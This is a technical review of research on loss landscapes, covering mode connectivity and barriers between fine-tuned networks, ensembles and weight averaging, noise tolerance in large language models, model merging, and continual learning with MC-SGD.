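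In a 2022 study reproduced in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis and colleagues looked for a sudden change in curvature rather than distance. They confirmed that runs sharing their early training end in a convex region of low loss. But simple measures of convexity showed no obvious change at the point in training when that outcome became fixed.

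The relationship between distance and barrier height varies by model. Kwok and colleagues found that ResNet-20 copies farther apart had much higher barriers between them. The relationship was also fairly clear for OLMo, but weak or absent for vision transformers and BERT. On QNLI, the distance between two fine-tuned BERT models barely predicted the barrier between them.

The distance account fits the evidence from extremely long training better. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a small instruction-tuned language model on math problems for 20,000 steps. At 15 points along the way, they interpolated between the current model and the original, and math accuracy never dropped sharply in between. They also interpolated between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was made by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly for programming.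 The two models solved 63.4% and 68.8% of the problems on a programming test, but a mixture with 40% of the weight on the Coder model solved only 18.2%. Both were published models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distance from that of the new data or the learning rate.

### What neither account explains

Two networks that start from identical random weights usually end with a barrier between them, even though the initial distance between them is zero. The distance account does not explain why they move apart. The stability account describes the early chaos but does not explain it, since the simple theory of growing gaps does not match the measurements. Random starting weights also do not always lead to a barrier. Kwok and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarnthein and colleagues in which a network started very close to a random one and was trained to imitate it. The network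 ended up far away but still in the same basin, and Kwok and colleagues do not know why this outcome differed from their own.

Some of Juneja and colleagues' BERT models split into separate basins even though they shared a pretrained checkpoint. Too little pretraining is an unlikely cause, because BERT's last checkpoint was the least stable on two of Kwok and colleagues' tasks. Distance does not explain the split well either, because it is barely correlated with the barriers in BERT. The same checkpoint can also be more stable on one task than on another, so stability depends on both the checkpoint and the task.

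## What takes a model out of the basin, and what does it lose?

High learning rates and long training can take a fine-tuned image classifier out of the basin it shares with other models from its checkpoint, and the classifier then does worse on new images. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) provides the main evidence. In the closest experiments on large language models, researchers added random noise to one model's weights and found that its abilities survived up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Those experiments did not test whether two fine-tuned models are linearly connected.

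### One checkpoint or five

Sadrtdinov and colleagues studied ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble helps most when its members make different mistakes, and models from a single basin tend to make similar ones. Starting each member from a separately pretrained checkpoint would avoid this, but pretraining is so expensive that developers usually release only one checkpoint, as *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out.

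The experiments used ten ResNet-50 checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet, five with labels (supervised) and five without (self-supervised). With supervised pretraining, ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint scored 85.65% on CIFAR-100, while ensembles drawn from all five checkpoints scored 86.82%. On SUN-397, a set of photographs of places, the scores were 62.23% and 64.65%. The gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.17 points. With self-supervised pretraining, the gaps were smaller on CIFAR-100 (0.77 points) and SUN-397 (1.27 points).

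The individual networks were equally accurate in both kinds of ensemble, so the gap came from how much they differed. The diversity score was the share of test images on which two networks disagreed, divided by the higher of their two error rates and multiplied by 100. On CIFAR-100 with supervised pretraining, pairs from the same checkpoint scored 60 and pairs from different checkpoints scored 83. Given their error rates, they disagreed on roughly 9% and 13% of the images, respectively. There was no significant accuracy barrier between networks from the same checkpoint.

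### Pushing a network outward

To find more varied networks without a second checkpoint, Sadrtdinov and colleagues used a cyclical learning rate, which rises and falls repeatedly. Their version of this method, known as a snapshot ensemble, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a network in the ordinary way and save a copy.
2. Raise the learning rate, so that large steps carry the network away from where it had settled.
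3. Lower the rate gradually until the network settles again, and save another copy.
4. Start the next cycle from the copy just saved, and continue until there are five.

A higher peak rate or a longer cycle takes the network farther. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pretraining, with peak rate and cycle length given as multiples of their values in ordinary fine-tuning.

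| How the five networks were made | Peak rate, cycle length | Average accuracy of one network | Diversity | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, one checkpoint | ordinary | 85.96% | 66 | 87.33% |
| Separate runs, five checkpoints | ordinary | 85.96% | 80 | 88.10% |
| Gentle cycles | ×0.25, ×1 | 85.87% | 47 | 86.57% |
| Best cycles | ×2, ×0.5 | 85.27% | 72 | 87.11% |
| Aggressive cycles | ×4, ×4 | 82.52% | 81 | 85.60% |

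Gentle cycles produced accurate networks that were too similar for combining them to help much. Stronger cycles made each network slightly worse, but the ensemble improved because the networks were more diverse. Aggressive cycles made the networks as diverse as those from five separate checkpoints but lowered their average accuracy by 3.4 points. The resulting ensemble of five was less accurate than one ordinary fine-tuned network.

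Only the aggressive cycles left the basin. Accuracy dipped on the line between the first and fifth networks they produced, while the gentle and best cycles showed no such barrier. This fits both the failures of high-learning-rate models in the soup experiments and the curvature bound, which allows higher barriers at greater distances.

Accuracy on test images fell with every cycle, even though accuracy on the training images rose or stayed at its maximum, so the networks were overfitting. Many settings of the weights can fit a small training set perfectly, whether or not they keep what the network learned from ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning stops near the checkpoint, where much of that knowledge survives. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect that cyclical training loses it because the method uses only the loss on the new task.

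To help separate the effect of moving away from that of the high learning rate, the researchers repeated the aggressive cycles with a penalty on distance from the first fine-tuned network. The penalty raised average accuracy from 82.52% to 85.65% and ensemble accuracy from 85.60% to 87.26%. The high rate and long cycles therefore did little harm when the network stayed close to the first one.

Another penalty, which protected the weights that mattered most for the pretraining task, barely helped. But the researchers tried only three strengths, and the strongest worked best, so a stronger one might have helped more. They also chose the strength of both penalties using the test images, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

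These experiments show that networks lose accuracy as they leave the basin, but not that leaving must always have this effect. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether staying in the basin is essential or their methods just explore the surroundings badly. The comparison is also with ordinary fine-tuned networks, not networks trained from scratch, so it does not show how much of pretraining's benefit remains at 82.5%.

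### Returning to the first fine-tuned network

In a snapshot ensemble, each cycle starts where the last one ended, so the damage accumulates. Sadrtdinov and colleagues proposed a variant, StarSSE, in which every later cycle starts from the first fine-tuned network instead. The later networks surround the first like the points of a star, so adding more does not take any of them farther out.

This method separates two steps that ordinary fine-tuning combines: reaching a region that is good for the new task, and exploring it. The first run starts from the checkpoint and uses a moderate learning rate to reach the region, and the later runs can then use a higher rate to explore it. On CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pretraining, the best version used four times the ordinary rate for half the ordinary time. Its networks were as diverse as those from the best snapshot cycles but more accurate on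 average (85.79% compared with 85.27%), and their ensemble reached 87.63%.

That is only 0.3 points better than separate runs from one checkpoint, and part of the advantage may come from tuning. Ensembles of separate runs reached 87.60% when the researchers varied the training settings between runs. The gain was larger on SUN-397 with supervised pretraining, where the star ensemble scored 64.20%, close to the 64.65% from five checkpoints. The method also beat separate runs in a larger experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet.

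The star networks also worked better for weight averaging. On CIFAR-100 with self-supervised pretraining, averaging their weights gave a single network about as accurate as the whole ensemble. Averaging the weights of networks that were fine-tuned separately gave no improvement over one of them, although there was no significant barrier between them.

The results varied by task. On CIFAR-10 with supervised pretraining, the star ensemble was slightly worse than separate runs (97.39% compared with 97.52%), and on clipart it was no better. On chest X-rays, it beat even ensembles from five checkpoints. With supervised pretraining, its individual X-ray networks averaged 53.93%, compared with 51.86% for ordinary fine-tuning. X-rays look little like ImageNet photographs, so a network may lose less by moving away from the checkpoint, but the experiments did not test this.

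Moving outward reduces accuracy more on damaged images. On CIFAR-100 photographs damaged by noise, blur and other changes, the individual star networks were 0.6 points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.2 points on the original photographs. As a result, the star ensemble did worse than separate runs on the damaged images, though the network made by averaging the star networks' weights did better.

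### Can one basin hold diverse networks?

Networks in one basin can make different mistakes, but ordinary training rarely finds ones that differ much. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, using classifiers trained from scratch. A single ResNet-20 averaged 73.44% on CIFAR-100, and an ensemble of five from separate basins scored 78.15%. An ensemble of five networks kept in one basin by the copying method of Frankle and colleagues scored 75.92%, so it achieved about half the gain of the separate-basin ensemble.

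Lion and colleagues then used distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, to transfer what networks in other basins had learned to networks within a single basin. This closed much of the remaining gap. A basin can therefore contain networks with quite different predictions, but finding them required distilling from networks outside it. The researchers deliberately left out pretrained networks, so their result does not show that the same would work around a pretrained checkpoint.

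### Random noise in language models

In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025, revised March 2026), Chen and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of a large language model and tested it again. The amount of noise, σ, is the typical change to a single weight.

The models included Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model, and the benchmarks covered general knowledge, math, coding and safe behavior. Scores barely changed up to a certain σ and then collapsed. Coding scores, for example, had fallen to zero by σ = 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the flat part a basin, but this report calls it a plateau to avoid confusion. They say pretraining creates a plateau for basic abilities, and later fine-tuning creates smaller ones inside it for particular skills.

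Chen and colleagues compared models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that the plateau widened with model size. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* points out that noise of a fixed total length does less harm in a wider network because it is spread over more weights. That effect can't explain this result, because Chen and colleagues fixed the noise per weight, so its total length was greater in larger models.

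A wide plateau does not guarantee stable fine-tuning either, given the barriers that Kwok and colleagues found between copies of heavily pretrained language models.

A random sample of directions can show that most are harmless, even though a space with billions of dimensions has too many to test them all. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions preserve safe behavior at σ = 0.01. Such a conclusion can rest on as few as 44 samples. If 10% of directions were harmful, the chance that 44 random ones would all be harmless would be 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%.

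This test measured safe behavior on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so it does not show that other abilities survive the same noise. Coding scores reached zero at a lower σ in the main experiments. The results are hard to reconcile unless safe behavior withstands noise much better than coding does or the experiments used different noise scales.

### Why the plateau has an edge

Scoring answers as right or wrong can itself create a plateau with a steep edge. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it chooses all 200 tokens correctly. Before each choice, the correct token scores higher than the next-best token by some margin, and noise in the weights randomly raises or lowers that margin.

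If the typical shift is a quarter of the margin, the wrong token wins about 3 times in 100,000, and over 99% of answers survive. If that shift doubles to half the margin, the wrong token wins about 2.3% of the time, and only about 1% of answers survive. Real tokens have different margins and their errors are not independent, but the example shows how a modest increase in noise can take a benchmark score from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

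A smooth measure, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, changes as the margin shrinks, even before the answer changes. That would explain why Chen and colleagues found smooth slopes with this kind of measure and flat floors with the kind that changes only when the answer does. On a smooth slope, the position of the basin's edge depends on how much deterioration one accepts.

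*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) sets that limit at a rise of 0.05 or 0.1 nats in the loss on held-out text. It reports how much noise was needed to reach each limit in 72 pretrained language models with 30 to 600 million weights. Models tolerated more noise when the margins of their correct predictions were larger relative to a measure of spread, with a rank correlation of 0.83 at both limits.

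Even right-or-wrong scores vary slightly across the plateau. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, adding noise to the weights at σ = 0.005. Some copies did better than the original on one task and worse on others, and the share that improved grew with model size. Selecting the 50 best copies for a task and combining their answers by vote produced large gains. Gan and Isola attribute these gains to a dense population of specialists around the pretrained weights.

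In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They added fixed random numbers to the output scores of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, then selected and voted as before. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for noisy weights with the same number of samples. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying varied answers, selecting and voting. These gains are not good evidence that useful specialists exist nearby, though they may still exist.

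### Random, ordinary and worst-case directions

A model can tolerate a long random step and still fail after a short one in the wrong direction. Adding random noise with σ = 0.001 to each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 0.001 × √(7 billion), or 84. But because the noise is spread across all the dimensions, it typically moves the model only about 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance. If the loss rises steeply in just a few directions, random noise barely moves the model along them. A step of length 84 straight along one of them would go 84,000 times as far in that direction.

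Chen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning directions were much closer to random directions than to the worst-case direction. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities as long as it stays on the plateau. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning moved the model in a direction closer to the worst case and quickly damaged it. The statistical test does not rule out such directions, because they can be a vanishingly small share of all directions.

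For the same reason, a plateau around one model does not show that two models fine-tuned from it are linearly connected. The line between them runs in a direction determined by training, and random samples provide little evidence about that direction. Averaging noisy copies is also a much easier test than averaging fine-tuned models, because independent noise partly cancels. Averaging two copies reduces the noise to about 71% of its level in either one, and averaging 50 reduces it to about 14%. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of 50 selected copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the result scored 62.0% on MATH-500, close to the original model's 63.3%.

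Qwen2.5-7B has a plateau under random noise, but Baumann and colleagues found a deep drop in programming accuracy along the line between its weights and those of its Coder version.

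## Do models fine-tuned on different tasks share a basin?

Two models fine-tuned on different tasks rarely share a basin for either task alone, because each does badly on the task it was not trained on. On a loss that combines several tasks, networks interpolated between the two models are often better than both. Most of the evidence comes from small models. The largest recent test, from 2026, averaged language models but did not measure the loss along the lines between them.

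### One line, two losses

Suppose model A has learned to judge film reviews and model B has learned to detect spam. For the networks between them in weight space, we can measure the loss on reviews, the loss on spam, or the sum of the two. The table gives invented losses for two such pairs of models.

| Share of B in the mixture | Overlapping pair: reviews | Spam | Sum | Separated pair: reviews | Spam | Sum |
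|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model A) | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 1 (model B) | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 |

In both pairs, B's loss on reviews is 1.20, so A and B can't share a low-loss region for reviews. In the overlapping pair, the line between A and B has no barrier in either task's loss or in their sum, and the midpoint network does both tasks fairly well. In the separated pair, each task has a barrier of 0.40, the sum has a barrier of 0.80, and no network on the line is good at both tasks. The absence of a barrier is therefore weaker evidence of a shared basin across tasks than within one, because a task's loss can rise steadily from low to high along the line without forming a barrier.

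Models fine-tuned on different tasks are also hard to compare because their output layers may differ. A spam detector has no outputs for film reviews, so it may score poorly on them even if the rest of its network would be useful for that task. Researchers can choose tasks with the same labels or fit a new output layer, and this choice affects the results.

### From one task to two in T5 and RoBERTa

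Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, started with pairs of models trained on the same task and then made the training data less and less alike. They mostly used T5, and their main tasks were MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and ReCoRD (reading comprehension). They tested 24 networks along the line between the two models in each pair.

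They compared ordinary fine-tuning with adapter tuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added modules with about 2.4% as many weights.

| What differed between the two runs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adapter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data | Connected | Slight dip near the midpoint |
| Starting values | Generally connected | Large drop |
| Learning rate or batch size | Connected | Sometimes a drop |
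| Training examples (two halves of one dataset) | Connected | Connected |

The learning rates differed by a factor of two or five, less than the tenfold difference that produced a barrier in the model soup experiments. Models fine-tuned on separate halves of a dataset were connected, so connection does not depend on memorizing the same examples.

Qin and colleagues suggest that adapters connect less well because they have fewer trainable weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since adapters with the same starting values were nearly connected. When the starting values differ, two sets of adapters share only the frozen network around them. A curved path did connect them without a significant drop in accuracy.

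Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 models on different datasets for the same task. One pair of datasets was MNLI and ANLI, a similar dataset of examples written to fool models. The other was film reviews and Yelp reviews. Along the line between each pair of models, accuracy on one dataset fell almost steadily while accuracy on the other rose, with no valley in between, as in the overlapping pair above.

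They also tracked individual training examples along the line from the MNLI model to the ANLI model. The first MNLI examples the mixtures got wrong were mostly ones on which the MNLI model had been unsure or inconsistent during training. The mixtures kept getting the easy MNLI examples right the longest, and the first ANLI examples they got right were also the easy ones.

To compare different tasks, the researchers pretrained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and saved checkpoints along the way. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on MNLI and another on SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each model scored near chance on the other's task, about 50% on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI. The researchers conclude that the solutions to different tasks are disconnected.

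Longer pretraining nevertheless brought the two tasks' regions closer together, from something like the separated pair to something like the overlapping one. With later checkpoints, accuracy was high on both tasks along a longer stretch of the line. With the checkpoint from step 60,000, no point on the line had low accuracy on both.

Qin and colleagues report this finding for only two pairs of tasks, MNLI with SST-2 and MNLI with QQP (judging whether two questions mean the same thing), using models from one pretraining run. They mention consistent results from pilot studies on other tasks but left them out to save energy. Each curve averages three runs, which could blur a barrier that appeared in only one, and they set no threshold for how large a drop counts as a barrier.

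Their results on a single task also fit poorly with later work. RoBERTa copies fine-tuned on MNLI were connected from step 6,250 of pretraining onward, after about 5% of the computation used to train BERT. But Kwok and colleagues found that pretraining BERT for longer did not consistently improve stability.

### Where fine-tuned language models lie

In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) compared versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned on 36 English text classification datasets. To avoid the chance-level scores when comparing across tasks, they replaced each model's output layer with a new one, trained it on the task of interest with the other weights frozen, and measured the loss on test data. This measures whether a model's representations contain what the task needs.

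The researchers first fine-tuned the checkpoint on each of 12 datasets with 20 seeds, and subtracted the checkpoint's weights from each resulting model to get its update. A clustering algorithm sorted the updates by direction into 12 clusters, which matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. When models for three kinds of task (inference between sentences, sentiment and topic) were sorted into three clusters, the clusters matched the tasks with 90% accuracy. The updates still grouped by dataset, not by amount of data, when the number of training examples varied from 200 to 3,000.

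Euclidean distance gave no clear clusters. Gueta and colleagues attribute this to the weights growing during training regardless of the data. So the direction of an update identifies its task quite well, but it doesn't show whether the loss stays low between two models.

Researchers measured the loss along 25 lines between models fine-tuned on MNLI and models fine-tuned on ESNLI, another inference dataset. Averaged across the inference datasets, the loss of the networks in between was about as low as at the ends or lower. The same was true between MNLI and SST-2 models when the loss was averaged over 12 varied datasets.

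Next, they sampled random mixtures of whole groups of models, which tests the interior of the region as well as the lines between models. They compared the mixtures with the fine-tuned models and with a group of models from outside the region.

| Models in the mixture | Outside group | Fine-tuned model beats outside model | Mixture beats outside model | Mixture beats fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
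| Fine-tuned on MNLI | Fine-tuned on other datasets | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned on inference datasets | Fine-tuned on other tasks | 75.3% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 12 varied datasets | Checkpoint plus random noise | 89.8% | 100% | 90% |

Each row uses the loss on the datasets in its first column, except that the second row leaves out ANLI. The random noise in the last row moved the checkpoint as far as fine-tuning typically did. This group is a weak baseline because adding random noise doesn't train the network.

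Gueta and colleagues conclude that each dataset has one convex basin, inside a larger one for its task and a still larger one for language tasks in general. But their method makes this result easier to find. They fitted a new output layer to each mixture of models, which can repair mismatches that would count as a barrier in an ordinary test. They also averaged over pairs of models, so poor results on the lines between a few pairs could go unnoticed. Juneja and colleagues had found several basins for a single dataset. Gueta and colleagues note this conflict but do not explain it.

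The loss rose quickly beyond the fine-tuned models, which puts them near the edge of the region, as with the image classifiers of 2020. The center was a good starting point for new training. For each of the 12 datasets, the researchers averaged models fine-tuned on the others, then trained only a small subset of the average's weights on the held-out dataset. This beat starting from the pretrained checkpoint on nine datasets, tied on two and lost on one. The average gain was 4.04 points according to the main text and 3.06 according to the abstract.

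### Photographs, clip art and sketches

DomainNet avoids mismatched outputs because its photographs, clip art and sketches all have the same classes, so Neyshabur and colleagues could test any of their 2020 models on any style. They interpolated between models fine-tuned on different styles, in five combinations of models and test images. In one, they interpolated between a photograph model and a sketch model and tested the result on clip art, which neither model had seen in fine-tuning.

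Accuracy rose in the middle of the line. Neyshabur and colleagues take this to suggest that all their fine-tuned models, across all three styles, share a basin.

That claim goes further than the evidence. Their definition requires the floor of a basin to be nearly level, but they estimated how level it is only for pairs of models trained on the same style. A model fine-tuned on sketches may be much worse at photographs than one fine-tuned on photographs, and then the floor slopes even if there is no barrier between the two models. The three styles are also closer to three datasets for one task than to three different tasks.

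In other comparisons, at least one model was trained on two styles together. One line, for example, ran from a model trained on photographs and clip art to one trained on clip art alone. The paper plots six such combinations but does not describe the results.

### When representations interpolate too

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked inside the networks on the line. Write h(W) for the activations of one layer, on a given input, in a network with weights W. Two models A and B have cross-task linearity if, at every layer and for every α between 0 and 1,

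h((1 − α)A + αB) ≈ (1 − α)h(A) + αh(B).

For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 in A and 4 in B, it should be about 3 in the midpoint network. This does not hold for networks in general, and the toy network with two weights is a counterexample.

One test used a small network pretrained on handwritten digits, with copies fine-tuned on digits rotated by different angles. Another used a residual network pretrained and fine-tuned on separate groups of five CIFAR-100 classes. In the last three layers or blocks, the mixed network's activations had nearly the same direction and length as the mixture of the two models' activations. This match was not trivial, because the two models' activations differed in direction.

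If the outputs interpolate exactly, there is no loss barrier between the models on any dataset. Cross-entropy is convex in a network's outputs, so the loss of an averaged output is never higher than the average of the losses. The loss at every point on the line between the models is therefore at most the weighted average of the losses at the ends. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for models with equal losses.

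They nevertheless say that models fine-tuned on different tasks are not linearly connected in the loss landscape. Their definition requires both models to perform about equally well on the same task, which such models usually don't. The overlapping pair is an example, since the loss slopes between the two models but has no hump.

The short distances plausibly explain the linearity. When a smooth network's weights change by a small enough amount, its activations change almost in proportion, so averaging two updates averages their effects. Zhou and colleagues likewise link the linearity to the flatness (low curvature) of the landscape and the distance between the models. Curvature and distance also limit the height of a barrier.

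### Averaging public fine-tunes

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested much larger models not trained with averaging in mind. They took four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. These included models for math, coding, finance and evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

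The researchers combined random sets of 2 to 10 versions, and then all 12, and measured average accuracy on 16 benchmarks. Of the six methods they tried, the simplest gave the most reliable gains. With their settings, it amounts to averaging the models' weights.

| Number of versions averaged | Share that beat the original model | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −1.11 points |
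| 2 | 49% | −0.02 points |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 points |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 points |

Hitit and colleagues also report that averages usually beat the best single version for three of the four original models. That comparison is unreliable because the same table shows 17% to 75% of single versions beating the best single version, which is impossible.

The good result from averaging doesn't establish that the 12 versions share a basin, because the average lies much closer to the original model than the versions do. Most of the updates were nearly at right angles to one another, so they partly cancel when averaged. If the updates are equally long, the average of all 12 is about 29% as long as each one. The average could therefore sit in a good region around the original model even if some of the versions lie outside it, beyond high barriers.

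The effect of scaling the average update supports this reading. Multiplying the update by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly changed accuracy, but multiplying it by 10 caused a large drop. Under the same assumptions, a factor of 1.9 puts the merged model about half as far from the original as a typical version is, and a factor of 10 puts it almost three times as far away as a typical version.

Two methods that reshape the updates before combining them often moved the weights 100 to 300 units from the original model, and more than 300 for the largest models, while plain averages generally stayed within 50. Merging all 12 versions lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points with one of these methods and 5.4 with the other. Hitit and colleagues think the merged models had left the original model's basin. The distances fit that explanation, but the methods also changed the direction of the update,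 and the researchers did not measure the loss along any line between two models.

A smaller experiment used six versions of Qwen3 with clearly separate specialties, three in math and three in medicine. An average of all six did about as well on each subject as an average of only that subject's three specialists. Adding the other three models therefore did little harm, though the scores would also be similar if both averages had stayed close to the original model.

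## How are multitask and sequentially trained solutions connected?

A straight low-loss line can connect a network trained on two tasks together to one trained on them in turn, provided both start from the same trained weights and the tasks have something in common. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2020) reported this in small image classifiers with no pretraining. The sequentially trained network had lost much of its accuracy on the first task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, while the multitask network had not. Later researchers measured some similar lines in pretrained models, but many studies of forgetting in language models don't measure connectivity.

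### A triangle of solutions

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on task 1, then trained two copies of it further. Training one copy on task 2 alone produced the sequential solution, and training the other on both tasks at once produced the multitask solution. Multitask training usually starts from random weights, but starting both copies from the same weights means that any difference between the solutions can't come from different starting points.

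The experiments used two benchmarks with five tasks each. In rotated MNIST, the network classifies handwritten digits that are rotated a further 22.5 degrees in each new task. In Split CIFAR-100, each task consists of photographs from five new classes. At each new task, the sequential copy trained only on that task, while the multitask copy trained on that task and all earlier ones.

The three solutions form a triangle in weight space:

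- From the task 1 solution to the multitask solution, the loss on task 1 stays low.
- From the multitask solution to the sequential solution, the loss on task 2 stays low.
- From the task 1 solution straight to the sequential solution, the loss on task 1 climbs.

Passing through the multitask solution on the way to the sequential one does not prevent forgetting. The loss on task 1 is low at the multitask solution and high at the sequential one, so it must rise somewhere on the side of the triangle that joins them. However, a good solution to both tasks can be reached from the task 1 solution, and training on task 2 alone does not find it.

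Two solutions are "connected" here if the loss stays low along the whole line between them. This is stricter than having no barrier, since forgetting can appear as a steady rise in loss along the line, with no peak in between.

Simpler measures did not distinguish the two outcomes. After five tasks, the sequential solution was closer to the task 1 solution than the multitask solution was, yet it was much worse at task 1. CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, gave roughly the same values for both.

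### Curvature and forgetting

A solution can be farther away and still forget less if it lies in a direction where the loss on task 1 curves only gently. Write w₁ for the task 1 solution, w₂ for the sequential solution and Δ = w₂ − w₁ for the move between them. The rise in task 1's loss, L₁, is then approximately

L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λ ‖Δ‖²,

where H is the Hessian, a table that records how the loss curves around w₁, and λ is the curvature in the steepest direction. The formula comes from a second-order expansion:

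1. Near w₁, the loss equals its value there, plus a term for the slope, a term for the curvature and smaller corrections.
2. Training on task 1 has brought the network to a minimum, where the slope is about zero, so the slope term disappears.
3. The curvature term remains. For a move of length d in a direction with curvature h, it equals ½hd².
4. The term is largest when the whole move follows the steepest direction, which gives the upper limit.

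For example, a move of length 0.5 in a direction with curvature 10 raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.25 = 1.25. A move four times as long in a direction with curvature 0.01 raises it by only 0.02.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on rotated MNIST by estimating the 50 directions of highest curvature around the task 1 solution (the Hessian's top eigenvectors). With five epochs (passes through the data) per task, the move to the sequential solution overlapped with these directions, while the move to the multitask solution was at nearly right angles to all of them.

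Starting in a direction of low curvature is not enough to prevent forgetting, however. When they lengthened training from 5 to 20 epochs, neither the move to the multitask solution nor the move to the sequential one overlapped with the 50 directions of highest curvature, but the sequentially trained network still forgot task 1. They conclude that the curvature must have changed along the way, so the approximation no longer held at the sequential solution. On this account, multitask training stays where the approximation is accurate.

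Another possibility is that the longer run traveled farther through moderately curved directions outside the top 50. The network had about 90,000 weights, so there were many such directions. A curvature of just 0.1 would raise the loss by 1.25 over a distance of 5. The overlap measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

### A shared start and related tasks

The first condition for the triangle is that the networks start from the same weights. On Split CIFAR-100, when the multitask network started from different weights, a region of high loss separated it from the task 1 solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the task 1 solution to a pretrained model because it starts later training in a good basin for task 1. On MNIST, loss along the lines stayed low even without a shared start, so the easiest problems don't require one.

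The second condition is that the tasks share some structure. The test of this condition used MNIST as the first task and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, as the second. Adding more random noise to the clothing pictures, or giving random labels to more of them, gradually disconnected the multitask and sequential solutions on task 2.

They also broke the connection on task 1 by leaving some of its digit classes out of the multitask training data. This result is less surprising, since the multitask network was then no longer trained to be accurate on those classes.

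It is unclear how much structure the tasks must share. Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained on permuted MNIST, in which each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed pattern. Scrambling removes any common strokes or edges, yet an algorithm built on the triangle came within about four points of multitask accuracy on 20 such tasks. The tasks still share labels and overall pixel values, which may be enough structure.

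### Training toward the multitask corner

The algorithm is called Mode Connectivity SGD, or MC-SGD. It looks for a solution that low-loss lines connect to both the old solution and the new one. For two tasks, it chooses the weights w that minimize

∫₀¹ [ L₁(w₁ + α(w − w₁)) + L₂(w₂ + α(w − w₂)) ] dα.

The first term sums the task 1 loss along the line from the task 1 solution to w. The second sums the task 2 loss along the line from the sequential solution to w. At α = 1, both losses are evaluated at w, so their sum is the ordinary multitask loss. The other values of α penalize any rise in loss along the two lines. In practice, five evenly spaced points on each line were enough.

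The full data for task 1 is no longer available at this stage, so MC-SGD estimates the first term from a small replay memory. A network can easily fit a few stored examples while failing on the rest of the task. To make this less likely, MC-SGD requires low loss along the whole line back to w₁, where the network was good at task 1.

With many tasks, one line to every earlier solution would be expensive, so the online version uses only two lines at a time:

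1. Start from the current combined solution, c, and train on the new task alone to reach a sequential solution, s.
2. Find weights w that keep the loss on the stored examples low along the line from c to w, and the loss on the new task low along the line from s to w.
3. Use w as the combined solution when the next task arrives.

The memory still holds examples from all earlier tasks, but c stands in for all the earlier solutions.

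The main test used 20 tasks, nearly all trained for one pass through the data, and stored one example per class per task. The table gives average accuracy on all 20 tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| Experience replay | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
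| Stable SGD | 80.1% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| MC-SGD | 85.3% | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Multitask training | 89.5% | 89.8% | 68.8% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Experience replay mixes stored examples into the new training data. Stable SGD stores nothing and instead adjusts settings such as the learning rate to reach flatter minima.

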